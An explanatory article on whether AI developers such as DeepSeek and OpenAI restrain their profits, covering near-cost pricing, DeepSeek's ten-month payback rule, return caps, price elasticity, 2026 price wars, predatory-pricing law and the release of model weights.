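# Profit restraint by AI developers: near-cost pricing, open release, return caps and their long-run effects

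## What counts as profit restraint

Profit restraint is a company's deliberate choice to earn less over a stated period than it expects it could. Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) say they practise some form of it. They sell access to their models at close to cost, publish the models for anyone to run, cap investors' returns, or write a public mission into their legal charters. People in the industry disagree about whether restraint leads to better long-run results than ordinary profit-seeking, and two of the best-known developers have taken seemingly opposite positions.

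In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told prospective investors that a company aiming for a small part of AI's gains is more likely to succeed than one aiming for a large part. A year earlier OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had announced that it would remove its cap on investors' returns. OpenAI (2025) said that making its services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Fast Company (2025) reported that removing the cap was also a condition of the company's last two funding rounds.

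Liang's side of this comes from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed (Feng, 2026, *South China Morning Post*). *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, is based on a record of more than 34,000 characters, which DeepSeek did not respond to questions about. The remark about taking less appeared on the news site ChainCatcher in June, some weeks before the transcript spread, so the gist is probably genuine even if some of the wording is not.

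The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Liang was talking mostly about prices and market share, while OpenAI was talking about how much of any profit its investors could keep. They may also have had different time spans in mind.

### What an AI company pays for

Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It is a fixed cost because it doesn't depend on how many questions the finished model answers. Answering requests is a variable cost because each answer uses chip time and electricity. Developers charge for answers by the token, a small unit of text, and business customers mostly buy tokens through an API, the paid interface that lets their own software send requests to the model.

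*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on financial contracts for computing, builds the cost of a token from both parts:

average cost per token = C_train / N_lifetime + C_marginal

Here C_train is the total cost of training, N_lifetime is the number of tokens the company expects to serve before it retires the model, and C_marginal is the cost of serving one more token. Suppose a hypothetical model costs $200 million to train and 20 cents per million tokens to serve. If it serves 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, training adds $2 per million and the average cost is $2.20. If it serves ten times as many, training adds 20 cents and the average is 40 cents. A price of 50 cents is well above the serving cost, far below the full cost at low volume, and slightly above the full cost at high volume. Calling a price "close to cost" therefore means little without stating which cost and what volume.

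A developer's fixed costs can far exceed its revenue. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, Huanqiu reported from the company's accounts. Even if serving customers had cost Zhipu nothing, its revenue would have covered less than a quarter of its research and development spending.

Chips fit neither category neatly. A company pays for them up front, then spreads the price over several years in its accounts. The natural way to judge such a purchase is by its payback period, the time the chips take to earn back their price. DeepSeek says it sets its API prices by a payback period of ten months. The same chip can train a new model or serve an old one, so when every chip is busy, the real cost of serving another request includes the value of the work it displaces.

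Margin is profit as a share of revenue. Gross margin deducts only the cost of providing the service, while operating margin also deducts research, training and staff. Public figures often fall between these definitions. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, put the revenue of the American developer Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. That spending covers more than serving customers' requests, so the ratio is not a gross margin. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion and its operating loss was $1.26 billion. Most of the difference came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Anyone claiming that a company earns "less than it could" therefore has to specify which measure of profit they mean.

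Some figures presented as margins are markups. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites a February 2025 DeepSeek analysis that put the profit on its R1 model at 545%. A margin can't exceed 100% of revenue, so the figure must be profit divided by cost, which is equivalent to a margin of about 84%. The calculation was theoretical and did not measure what DeepSeek earned.

### Maximum profit, and the power to charge for it

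To maximise profit is to choose, among the prices and plans open to a company, the one with the highest expected profit. For a single product in a single period,

profit = (p − c) × q(p) − F

where p is the price, c the cost of serving one unit, q(p) the quantity customers buy at that price, and F the fixed cost. F does not change with the price, so it has no effect on which price is best. It only affects whether the business was worth starting. A company that raises its prices "to pay for training" is therefore either correcting a price that was too low for maximum profit or explaining itself badly.

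What does matter is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity bought when the price changes by one per cent. At the profit-maximising price, the margin over serving cost equals one divided by the size of the elasticity:

(p − c) / p = 1 / |elasticity|

If a 1% price rise cuts a seller's sales by 4%, the most profitable margin is 25% of the price, so a service that costs 20 cents should sell for about 27. If sales fall by only 2%, the most profitable margin is 50% and the price is 40 cents. If sales fall by less than 1% (an elasticity below one), the formula gives no sensible answer, because a higher price brings in more revenue and leaves fewer tokens to serve. A seller who keeps its price in that range has misjudged its customers, is using the low price to gain something later, or is giving profit away.

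Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above the cost of supplying one more unit without losing its customers to rivals. It depends on the elasticity of demand for that seller's product, which can be high even when demand across the whole market barely responds to price. A 10% price rise that would not make customers stop using AI may well make them switch suppliers.

Good measurements of how customers respond to price are scarce. *State of AI* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many developers' models, and found that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If a single seller faced that elasticity, it could double its price and keep about 96% of its sales, so every seller on the platform could easily earn more by charging more. But the study compares different models, and more expensive models tend to be better, so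 differences in quality probably hide much of the effect of price. *AI Token Futures Market* ranks customers by how strongly they react to price, from independent developers, who react most, through users of consumer chatbots and makers of business software, to robotics and medical systems, which need answers continuously and hardly react at all. That ordering is plausible, and it implies that a developer can have market power over hospitals even if it has none over hobbyists.

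Market concentration is a rougher guide. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for running language models, reports that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly the change from two equal companies to five. Developers therefore have less room to charge high prices than they did, whether or not they choose to restrain profits.

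### Which decision each practice limits

Writers tend to count several practices as profit restraint. Each limits a different decision without restricting the others.

| Practice | Decision it limits | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Near-cost pricing | Price | Keep its models secret; pay all profit to shareholders |
| Open weights | Exclusivity | Charge what it likes for its own service; keep the next model private |
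| Return cap or windfall clause | Distribution of profit | Charge as much as customers will pay |
| Public-benefit charter | Objective | Earn and pay out the maximum, if directors think that serves the mission |

Near-cost pricing means setting the price by a fixed, modest return over cost instead of by what customers would pay. The customers get the difference. (It is the companies' own description, and a "modest" return can turn out to be a large one.)

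Open weights are a trained model's parameters, published so that others can run and modify the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights under the MIT licence, which lets businesses use the model without paying. The developer gives up its position as the only supplier and some control over price, because other companies can host the same model and charge less.

A return cap is a contractual limit on how much an investor can receive, with any excess going elsewhere. OpenAI (2019) capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment and assigned the rest to a nonprofit. A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a share of its profits if they become extremely large. Both apply to money the company has already made, so a company could charge monopoly prices without violating its cap. Neither costs anything until profits are very large, but investors can still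 object strongly, because the small chance of an enormous return may be much of what they are paying for.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that the law requires to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Its directors may accept lower profits for the company but are not obliged to. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company became a PBC in which every holder has ordinary stock when it finished restructuring in October 2025. In the table's terms, it gave up a limit on the distribution of profit and took on a duty about its objective. Because these restrain different things, it is hard to say whether OpenAI is now more or less restrained overall.

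### Compared with what, and for how long?

Judging whether a company is restraining its profit requires comparing what it expects to earn with what it would expect to earn from its most profitable alternative, given the same models, chips and rivals over the same period. A low profit by itself is not evidence of restraint.

A company shows profit restraint only if it gives up profit it could actually have earned. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its Fable 5 model, while DeepSeek had been charging $0.87 for V4-Pro, the more expensive of its two main models. Few customers would have paid $50 for V4-Pro, so the $49 gap doesn't measure what DeepSeek gave up. Its forgone profit, if any, is the difference between its profit at $0.87 and its profit at the most profitable price its own customers would have accepted.

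Whether a company is restraining its profits depends on how much it expects to make, not how much it ends up making. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, but a company that loses money while trying to make it, or invests in something that fails, has not shown restraint.

Whether a low price is a sacrifice or an investment depends just as much on the period over which earnings are counted. Suppose a developer can charge a high price and earn $100 million a year for three years, or charge a low price and expect to earn $60 million, then $90 million, then $170 million as its customers multiply. The low price gives up $40 million in the first year but brings in $20 million more over all three. It stays ahead even if the developer discounts later earnings at 10% a year.

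If taking less now increases later profit, the company gives up nothing over the longer period, so anyone who defends restraint as profitable is describing patience rather than sacrifice. Liang seems to partly accept this. In the transcript hosted by Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, he calls restraint a strategy and says that a higher price might bring in more in the short term, but that the long-term effect is hard to tell. He claims that restraint improves the chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. His position is consistent if he gives up profit over a year or two for a higher probability of AGI. It may also be compatible with DeepSeek becoming extremely rich, though the restraint would then not be a sacrifice over every period.

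### Four other reasons for a low price

Companies that want as much profit as they can get also charge low prices, for at least four reasons.

Developers that charge low prices may want to build a customer base and charge it more later. In a July 2024 interview translated by MR Online, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had accidentally set off that year's price war among Chinese developers. He said DeepSeek had priced slightly above its own costs, and bigger companies with higher costs then matched the price at a loss, much as internet companies used to subsidize their services to win users. Liang is not a neutral witness to his rivals' motives, but if he is right, the same price earned DeepSeek a small profit while its rivals took losses to gain market share. That tactic works only if customers stay. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026)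 points out that a buyer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one string of text. A bank that has built and tested its software around one model is probably less likely to switch.

A developer may also set a price below its current cost because it expects costs to fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* documents a fall in token prices of about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under threefold a year. Suppose costs fall at the same rate, and a developer signs a one-year contract at 67 cents per million tokens for a service that costs it $1 at signing. It loses money on every token until the fifth month, when its cost drops below the price. By the end of the year, the cost is about 34 cents. If the customer uses the service evenly, the average cost over the year is about 61 cents and the contract makes money. A rival who looked only at the first month would mistake this profitable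 contract for charity or dumping.

Giving away one product can help sell another. A company that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing. Yet business customers are DeepSeek's biggest source of revenue, and ChinaTalk infers that they must be paying for API tokens. The free weights may well attract some of those customers by making engineers familiar with the model and letting businesses test it before paying. To that extent, releasing the weights counts as marketing rather than profit restraint.

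Competition may also force a developer to keep prices low. Liang told the investors that there are too many developers, and the gaps between them are too small, for anyone to make windfall profits, and that prices in China were already low enough for a price war, according to the translation in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology business. A seller in that position gives up no profit by charging little, because its customers would leave if it charged more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* offers some statistical support for this explanation. It finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and interprets it as a shift from price cuts driven by better technology to cuts driven by competition. Its Chow test, which checks whether one trend line fits the data before and after a given date, can show that the trend changed but not why, and cheaper technology and stronger competition arrived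 at about the same time.

A developer that charges 30 cents for something that costs 25 cents to serve could be choosing to limit its profit, getting customers to depend on it, waiting for costs to fall, promoting another product, or charging as much as it can. It could easily be doing several of these at once, and its managers might disagree about which. A price list isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because it shows what customers pay but not what they would have paid or what the company expects next year.

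### Evidence that would tell them apart

One sign of profit restraint is a commitment that is hard to reverse. A price is about the easiest commitment for a company to reverse. In May 2026 DeepSeek announced a "permanent" 75% discount on its V4 models and started another price war, but by the end of June it was planning surcharges for busy hours, as Jiang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. On 16 August it raised the price of V4-Pro from $0.87 to $3.96 per million output tokens at peak hours, and to half that at other times, according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. The discount had left a quarter of the original price, so the new peak rate, just over four and a half times the discounted one, more than cancelled it about three months after it was announced.

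Legal promises last longer. OpenAI's return cap stood for more than six years, and removing it took nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, though the company had written in 2019 that it might update the arrangement as the world changed. Published weights are the hardest to take back because nobody can recall the copies, but a developer can still decline to publish its next model.

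A statement can also be a commitment if the speaker loses something by making it. Telling investors that profit is not the priority should put some of them off. One investor who took part in the negotiations told Liu that his firm stayed out because DeepSeek had disclosed too little about its commercial plans and about how investors would get their money back. But DeepSeek still raised about 51 billion yuan, including some 20 billion from Liang himself, so it lost little funding by being candid.

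Better evidence would show a company passing up profit it could have made. The clearest case is a seller with more customers than it can serve. Keeping the price low can't increase its sales, so every cent below the price that would bring demand in line with supply is profit forgone, at least in the short term. OpenAI described itself in this position in the same May 2025 letter that announced the end of the cap. It said it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and was imposing usage limits and running its systems slowly. To maximize profit that month, it would have raised prices until demand fell to what it could supply. Its choice not to do so counts as restraint over a short period, but the customer-base explanation fits at least as well.

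DeepSeek's August price increase is another way to test whether its old price was restrained. If its customers stayed, they would probably have paid more all along and the old price did forgo profit, whereas if they left, competition had been setting the price. The result will be hard to interpret, partly because the whole market is growing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in early 2024 to 164 trillion by the autumn of 2026. A developer can therefore sell more tokens every month while losing market share, and only its share of revenue is informative. Cheaper off-peak hours will also change when customers use the model. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* also mentioned a possible fuller release of V4-Pro at about the same time.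 A better model would keep customers at a higher price whether or not they would have paid more for the old one.

A company's behaviour once it has market power should be the strongest evidence of whether it is restraining its profits. A developer that kept prices low to win customers, or only because of competition, will then raise them. One that set its price in anticipation of lower costs can hold that price while its margin grows. A developer that practises near-cost pricing should keep raising and lowering its price with its costs, even when nothing forces it to. No AI developer has yet been dominant for long enough to test this properly. The closest available test is a shortage of computing power, which temporarily gives every seller with working chips some power over price.

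DeepSeek raised its prices when demand was straining its capacity and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It said the new rates would "allocate resources more reasonably". Peak pricing does shift work to off-peak hours, but that only explains why peak tokens should cost more than off-peak ones, not why the off-peak price also more than doubled. The increase would count as near-cost pricing only if the cost of providing a token had risen by a similar factor, or if the old price had been too low to recover the cost of DeepSeek's machines in ten months.

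## Pricing close to cost: DeepSeek's ten-month rule

Liang Wenfeng described DeepSeek's prices as restrained well before he quantified that restraint. In the July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates with notes, he said the company's principle was neither to subsidise its customers nor to make "exorbitant profits".

He was talking about DeepSeek-V2, a model the company had released that May. The interviewers put the cost of using it at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the saving came from a new design for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. The design needed only 5–13% as much memory as the usual one, so the same chips could serve more requests at once.

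Zhipu cut prices five days later, though only on an entry-level product, according to Liang. He thought ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to follow properly, by cutting the price of its flagship model to match DeepSeek's. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their prices too. Writing in Fortune that month, Lim (2024) described an earlier price war among Chinese electric-car makers, which had begun in October 2022.

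Liang said that taking customers from rivals was not DeepSeek's main purpose. That may be true, but a company whose costs had just fallen far below its rivals' might well have chosen a low price whatever it thought about profit. He didn't say how far above cost the price was.

### The rule and its source

In May 2026 he told investors that he thought ten months was a reasonable payback period for a server, given the risk and the money spent beforehand, although a company's accounts might spread the cost over three or five years. He added that a company trying to maximise profit would charge more.

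DeepSeek has not confirmed the leaked record, which should be read with caution. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), the fullest text of the pricing passage, reproduces a PDF that circulated online and dates the meeting to 20 May. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and an AI tool tidied it without marking who was speaking. The site's editors did not check it against the recording and warn that names and numbers may be wrong. One obvious error is the name "DDCP" for a model whose price Liang describes cutting to a quarter. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) gives the name as V4.

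The ten-month figure is probably right. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, checked the record of the meeting with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution said that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine. Most other Chinese reports add little, since they seem to rely on the same document.

DeepSeek's finances also provide some evidence. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an English adaptation of an article from the Chinese outlet LatePost, cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. A ten-month payback on machines that last five years implies a margin of 83.3%. The match is almost suspiciously close, given that DeepSeek cut V4's price by three-quarters partway through those months.

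### What a ten-month payback is worth

Take a hypothetical server that costs $300,000. To repay that in ten months it must earn $30,000 a month. If it keeps earning at that rate, it brings in $1.08 million over three years, or 3.6 times its price, and $1.8 million over five years, or 6 times its price. In general,

total earnings / purchase price = L / P

gross margin = 1 − P / L

where L is the machine's working life in months and P is the payback period. The margin here deducts only the cost of the machine. With a ten-month payback, it is 72% for a three-year life and 83% for a five-year life.

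Liang calls this a sixfold profit, evidently assuming five years of earnings. Strictly, the machine earns six times its purchase price, which leaves five times the price after paying for it. Training and staff have to come out of that. Power may have to as well, since the transcript is unclear on whether the ten-month figure is based on earnings before or after electricity. If power and hosting take $3,000 of the $30,000 each month, payback takes just over eleven months and five-year earnings after those costs fall to 5.4 times the price.

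The assumption of steady earnings matters much more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the price of AI, adjusted for quality, falls by about 70% a year because developers keep releasing models that offer more for the money, while the posted prices of existing models hardly fall. A server can run the new models too, so its earnings need not fall that quickly. If they halve each year, the server still repays itself in ten months, but it brings in just under $700,000 over five years, or 2.3 times its price. If they fall by 70% a year, the total is only 1.7 times its price. A quick payback protects the owner against falling earnings, which may be part of what Liang meant by risk.

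The ten-month rule still allows a generous return. An investor content with 15% a year on the same server would need about $7,000 a month if earnings held steady for five years, less than a quarter of what the rule requires. If earnings halved every year, the investor would need about $15,000 a month in the first year, roughly half the rule's figure. Both sums leave out power, staff and training. One person at the meeting wrote that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang conceded that DeepSeek had room to cut prices further.

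### The 545% figure

DeepSeek had already published numbers that pointed to a similar return. On 1 March 2025 it released data on one day's use of its V3 and R1 models, set out in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Running the service that day cost $87,072, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. If DeepSeek had charged R1's price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, a 545% markup over that cost.

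Revenue in that calculation is about 6.5 times cost, close to the sixfold return under the ten-month rule. This is partly a coincidence, because the 2025 figure uses the cost of renting chips and the 2026 rule uses the cost of buying them. The $87,072 covers the rent on about 1,814 chips for a full day, so at the theoretical revenue each chip would have brought in about $12.90 an hour, and an eight-chip server about $75,000 a month. A server bought for $300,000 would have earned back its price in four months, or in ten if DeepSeek had collected 40% of the theoretical revenue.

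DeepSeek's actual revenue is unknown. The company said it was "substantially lower" because V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* adds that charging everyone R1's price would probably have driven many users away, and that the calculation seems to omit research and training. ChinaTalk later mistakenly described the $562,027 as what R1's API earned on an average day. The figure is closer to a ceiling on what DeepSeek could have billed for that day's traffic.

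### Near which cost?

According to Zhou, AI companies that price from cost generally count computing, networking, storage and maintenance, and leave out research, sales and salaries. Prices that return six times those costs are far above cost. They give a gross margin of 83%, which most businesses would consider very high, though Liang himself told the investors that a very high profit margin in this industry would be "abnormal", in Momentum Asia's translation.

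DeepSeek's prices look much lower relative to cost when all its spending is counted. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the meeting, Liang estimated that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover everything, including research. At a gross margin of 83%, that puts costs other than serving customers at about $830 million a year. For 2026 he suggested business revenue of a few hundred million dollars. If it is $400 million, serving those customers would cost about $67 million, bringing total costs to about $900 million. DeepSeek would then have to charge 2.25 times as much to break even on the same sales, even though its price would already be six times the cost of the hardware.

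These are rough numbers from an unreliable transcript, but the general picture is probably right. DeepSeek earns a lot on each token but does not yet sell enough of them to pay for its research. Investors don't seem to be basing its valuation on this year's sales. Liu reports an estimated valuation of 325 to 351 billion yuan, about 120 to 130 times revenue of $400 million.

"Near cost" is more defensible as a description of DeepSeek's pricing method, in which prices follow costs. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, whose design cut the need for high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) to a quarter in one costly part of the process. Zhou writes that DeepSeek then lowered two of its prices, for output and for input already stored on its servers. The rule predicts such a cut, but competition could also have caused it.

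The August increase is harder to reconcile with the rule. If the old price of $0.87 per million output tokens gave a ten-month payback, the new peak price of $3.96 would repay a machine in about 2.2 months and the off-peak price in 4.4, assuming that costs and use stayed the same and other charges rose in proportion. Liang says he also priced V4 high at first because he feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter. If the lower price met the ten-month standard, the original one would have repaid the machines in two and a half months. Both times DeepSeek charged well above its rule when it was worried about running out of capacity, so the rule may describe what it charges when it has machines to spare.

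### Would customers pay double?

Liang's argument that DeepSeek gives up profit rests on how its customers respond to price. He told investors that raising the price by half, or even doubling it, would barely change how many tokens customers used, and that doubling it would nearly double revenue. He gave the same reason for not cutting the price further, saying that everyone could already afford the service, so a lower price would add little use.

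If the price elasticity of demand is a constant e, doubling the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2^e and revenue by 2^(1+e). The table shows the results for a seller that starts with a gross margin of 83.3%. These results depend on serving costs falling in proportion to the quantity sold, which happens only if the seller has another use for the freed machines.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue | Gross profit |
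|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −13% | +74% | +92% |
| −0.5 | −29% | +41% | +56% |
| −1.1 | −53% | −7% | +3% |
| −1.5 | −65% | −29% | −22% |

Liang's description fits the first row, or even less responsive demand. The ten-month rule's margin of 83.3% maximises profit when elasticity is about −1.2. If DeepSeek's customers respond less strongly than that, it is giving up profit.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) made the best available measurement in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, where several hosts often sell the same open model at different prices. They tracked how use shifted from day to day as those prices changed, so differences in quality between models don't distort the result as they do in *State of AI*. Their preferred estimates put the size of the elasticity just above one, uncomfortably close to the turning point. They call the result preliminary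 and say they couldn't fully rule out that demand was affecting prices as well as the reverse.

That estimate is for one host selling one model, and demand across the whole market should respond less to price. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that cheaper tokens will, in the short run, raise use enough to increase total spending, an effect known as a Jevons paradox. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives a newer estimate of how price affects the number of tokens customers use per request. The elasticity is −0.12, too imprecise to be sure of the sign. This fits Liang's impression that people don't ration their use at these prices, but it leaves out customers who take their requests to another seller.

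DeepSeek's elasticity could be higher or lower than the one measured for hosts on OpenRouter. OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch, and businesses that use DeepSeek's API directly may put up with a price increase for months. In the Azure data that Demirer and colleagues also examined, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several gave one of them over 90% of their traffic. But daily price changes reveal little about what customers do after a year, and more of them would probably leave given that much time.

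Liang may also have drawn the wrong lesson from his own price cuts. When DeepSeek cuts its price and rivals follow, few customers have a reason to move, so use barely changes and demand looks unresponsive. Rivals have much less reason to follow an increase, so DeepSeek could lose many customers by raising its price. Economists say a seller in this position faces a kinked demand curve. Rivals did cut their prices after V4, as Chang reported in *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China’s cloud providers*.

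On this evidence, Liang is probably right that DeepSeek could earn more for a few months by charging more. But his claim that doubling the price would nearly double revenue looks much too strong over a longer period.

### A price that leaves other hosts no profit

Anyone with enough chips can run DeepSeek's published models and sell access to them, without having paid to train them. Liang told investors that this would not reduce DeepSeek's revenue as long as it kept to its ten-month rule. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundredfold return, he said, an outside host satisfied with twentyfold could undercut it. At sixfold, outside hosts would make no profit because they could not match DeepSeek's costs.

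This resembles limit pricing, in which an established seller keeps its price low enough that newcomers expect to lose money. If c is DeepSeek's cost per token and h is an outside host's, DeepSeek can charge up to h without attracting that host. Because it is more efficient, it can earn up to h − c per token. A limit price can therefore be very profitable, and a company may choose one purely to protect its later earnings.

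Liang guessed that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times DeepSeek's. Suppose a host's costs are four times as high, so that its $300,000 server earns $7,500 a month at DeepSeek's prices. If earnings stay level for five years, the host recovers the price of the server in 40 months and makes a thin return of about 18% a year before power and staff. If earnings halve each year, it takes in only about $174,000 over the five years and never recovers that price. Liang's claim is plausible, but it holds only if prices keep falling or the gap in costs is larger than fourfold.

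Hosts have mostly stayed in the market anyway. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling access to models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them offering some of the same open models. In June 2025 the American host Fireworks charged $3.00 per million input tokens and $8.00 per million output tokens for an updated R1, according to *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). DeepSeek's published prices for R1 that March were $0.55 and $2.19. Fireworks did not undercut DeepSeek, which supports Liang's claim, but it still had customers, including the researchers who ran that study. Some customers may have wanted faster service or preferred not to send data to China.

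A large cloud company can also accept little or no profit on tokens if selling them brings in customers for its other services. Zhou reports that Tencent Cloud cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by as much as 97.5% in June 2026. If Tencent's costs really are several times DeepSeek's, it may have been selling at a loss, and a limit price does not keep out a competitor willing to do that.

Liang's account of other hosts is also hard to reconcile with his claim that he could double the price and keep nearly all his sales. At double the price, the host with fourfold costs would earn $15,000 a month from its server and recover its money in 20 months. More hosts would enter and offer customers a lower price. His account and his claim could both be true for a short time, while hosts were still buying machines and adapting their software. Over a year or two, though, publishing the weights limits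 how much DeepSeek can charge, so the profit it gives up through pricing alone is smaller than he suggests. If it gives up more than that, it does so by publishing the weights.

### The price wars of 2026

Zhou found only two basic pricing methods among Chinese developers. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi lean towards pricing from cost, while most of the others start from how they want a model to compare with its competitors in quality and price, and use cost more as a check. Before a launch, their staff measure what the model costs to run, look at outside evaluations and feedback from test customers, and then pick a price band.

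Even a price close to cost can be high for a large model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. The hardware distributor Openzeka ran it on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which handled about 4 million input and 4 million output tokens an hour. Zhou calculates that at a rent of $8.99 an hour per chip, a million input tokens and a million output tokens would together cost about $17.70. Moonshot's own cost will differ, but the company could hardly match DeepSeek's prices on a model this large without losing money.

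Even so, several companies announced large price cuts in 2026. In May Xiaomi cut some API prices for its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% and called the reduction permanent. Others raised prices that year. The Wire China reports that the price of one of Tencent's own models rose as much as fourfold, and that ByteDance raised the price of its video generator, Seedance, three times in April. Zhipu raised its subscription price by 30% in February, saying it had to invest more in computing power.

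The cuts and the increases can be compatible, because a developer can cut the price of a model that has many close substitutes while raising the price of a more distinctive service that it lacks enough chips to supply. The headline percentage also tends to be the largest cut on the price list, which may apply to an item that few customers buy.

American developers still charge far more per token. In August, DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro was $3.96, about a thirteenth of the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5, and its off-peak price was about a twenty-fifth. The gap has begun to affect prices in the United States. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Opus 5 would still cost about six times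 V4-Pro's peak price.

Per-token prices make a model look cheaper than it is if it needs more tokens to do the same job or fails more often. Demirer and colleagues compared models of similar measured intelligence and still found open ones about 90% cheaper than closed ones in 2025. But open models never had much more than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and their share had been falling since August. Fortune (2026) has since judged Chinese models competitive with American ones on capability, but many buyers still seem to want something that benchmarks and price lists don't measure, such as reliability or a supplier they trust.

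### When a low price breaks the law

Low prices are illegal in the United States only under narrow conditions. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must show that the seller priced below an appropriate measure of its own cost and had a realistic chance of recovering its losses by charging more once competition had weakened. The Court left open which measure of cost to use, and lower courts have mostly used average variable cost or something close to it. For an AI company, that would be roughly the cost of serving requests, excluding the cost of training a model it has already built.

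Two Chinese laws restrict selling below cost. The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids a dominant company from doing so without a valid reason, and under the regulator's 2023 rules, officials should focus on average variable cost. A company with at least half the market is presumed dominant. The Price Law of 1997 applies to sellers of any size, but only if they price below cost in order to drive out competitors or monopolise the market. A 1999 regulation under the Price Law defined cost more broadly, to include administrative and sales expenses.

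DeepSeek's price would be hard to challenge under the variable-cost tests, since it is several times the cost of serving a request. A limit price is also normally lawful, because the seller still makes money on each sale and keeps rivals out by being more efficient. DeepSeek is more vulnerable under the broader Chinese definition, because its revenue probably doesn't yet cover its full costs, but a complainant would still have to prove that it meant to drive competitors out.

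The rivals that Liang accused of matching his 2024 price at a loss would be more vulnerable to a predatory pricing claim than DeepSeek, but an American plaintiff would still struggle to show how they could recover their losses. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that a leading model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within about twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from other companies. A developer that priced its current rivals out of the market might have only a few months to charge more before another company released a better model.

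## Giving away model weights

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies sell it, whereas a developer that only charges a low price remains the sole seller. A developer that publishes weights can also never withdraw the model, and it loses control over how people use it, because its staff can't see requests sent to other companies' machines or close an abuser's account there.

A developer that gives away its model weights still has its own API, and it usually knows better than anyone how to run the model cheaply. Some customers also pay for help with a model they could download for free. According to 虎嗅网's August 2026 survey of open-model licences, Zhipu earned 534 million yuan, 74% of its 2025 revenue, from installing models on customers' own machines, although it has published its main models under the MIT licence since GLM-4.5. Some of that income probably came from earlier models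 with stricter terms.

The developer also decides who gets its next model first. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, has a paid agreement with Moonshot AI. DigitalOcean's chief executive told Reuters that the deal includes early access to Moonshot's next generation of models and help running its models efficiently.

### What happens to the price

The earlier hypothetical model cost $200 million to train and costs its developer 20 cents per million tokens to serve. Suppose two other hosts can serve it for 25 and 40 cents. If all three have spare machines, each can take the others' customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls to just under 25 cents, where only the developer still makes money. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The other hosts never paid for training, so their costs don't keep the price high enough to recover it. On 100 trillion tokens, the developer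 earns about $5 million towards its $200 million.

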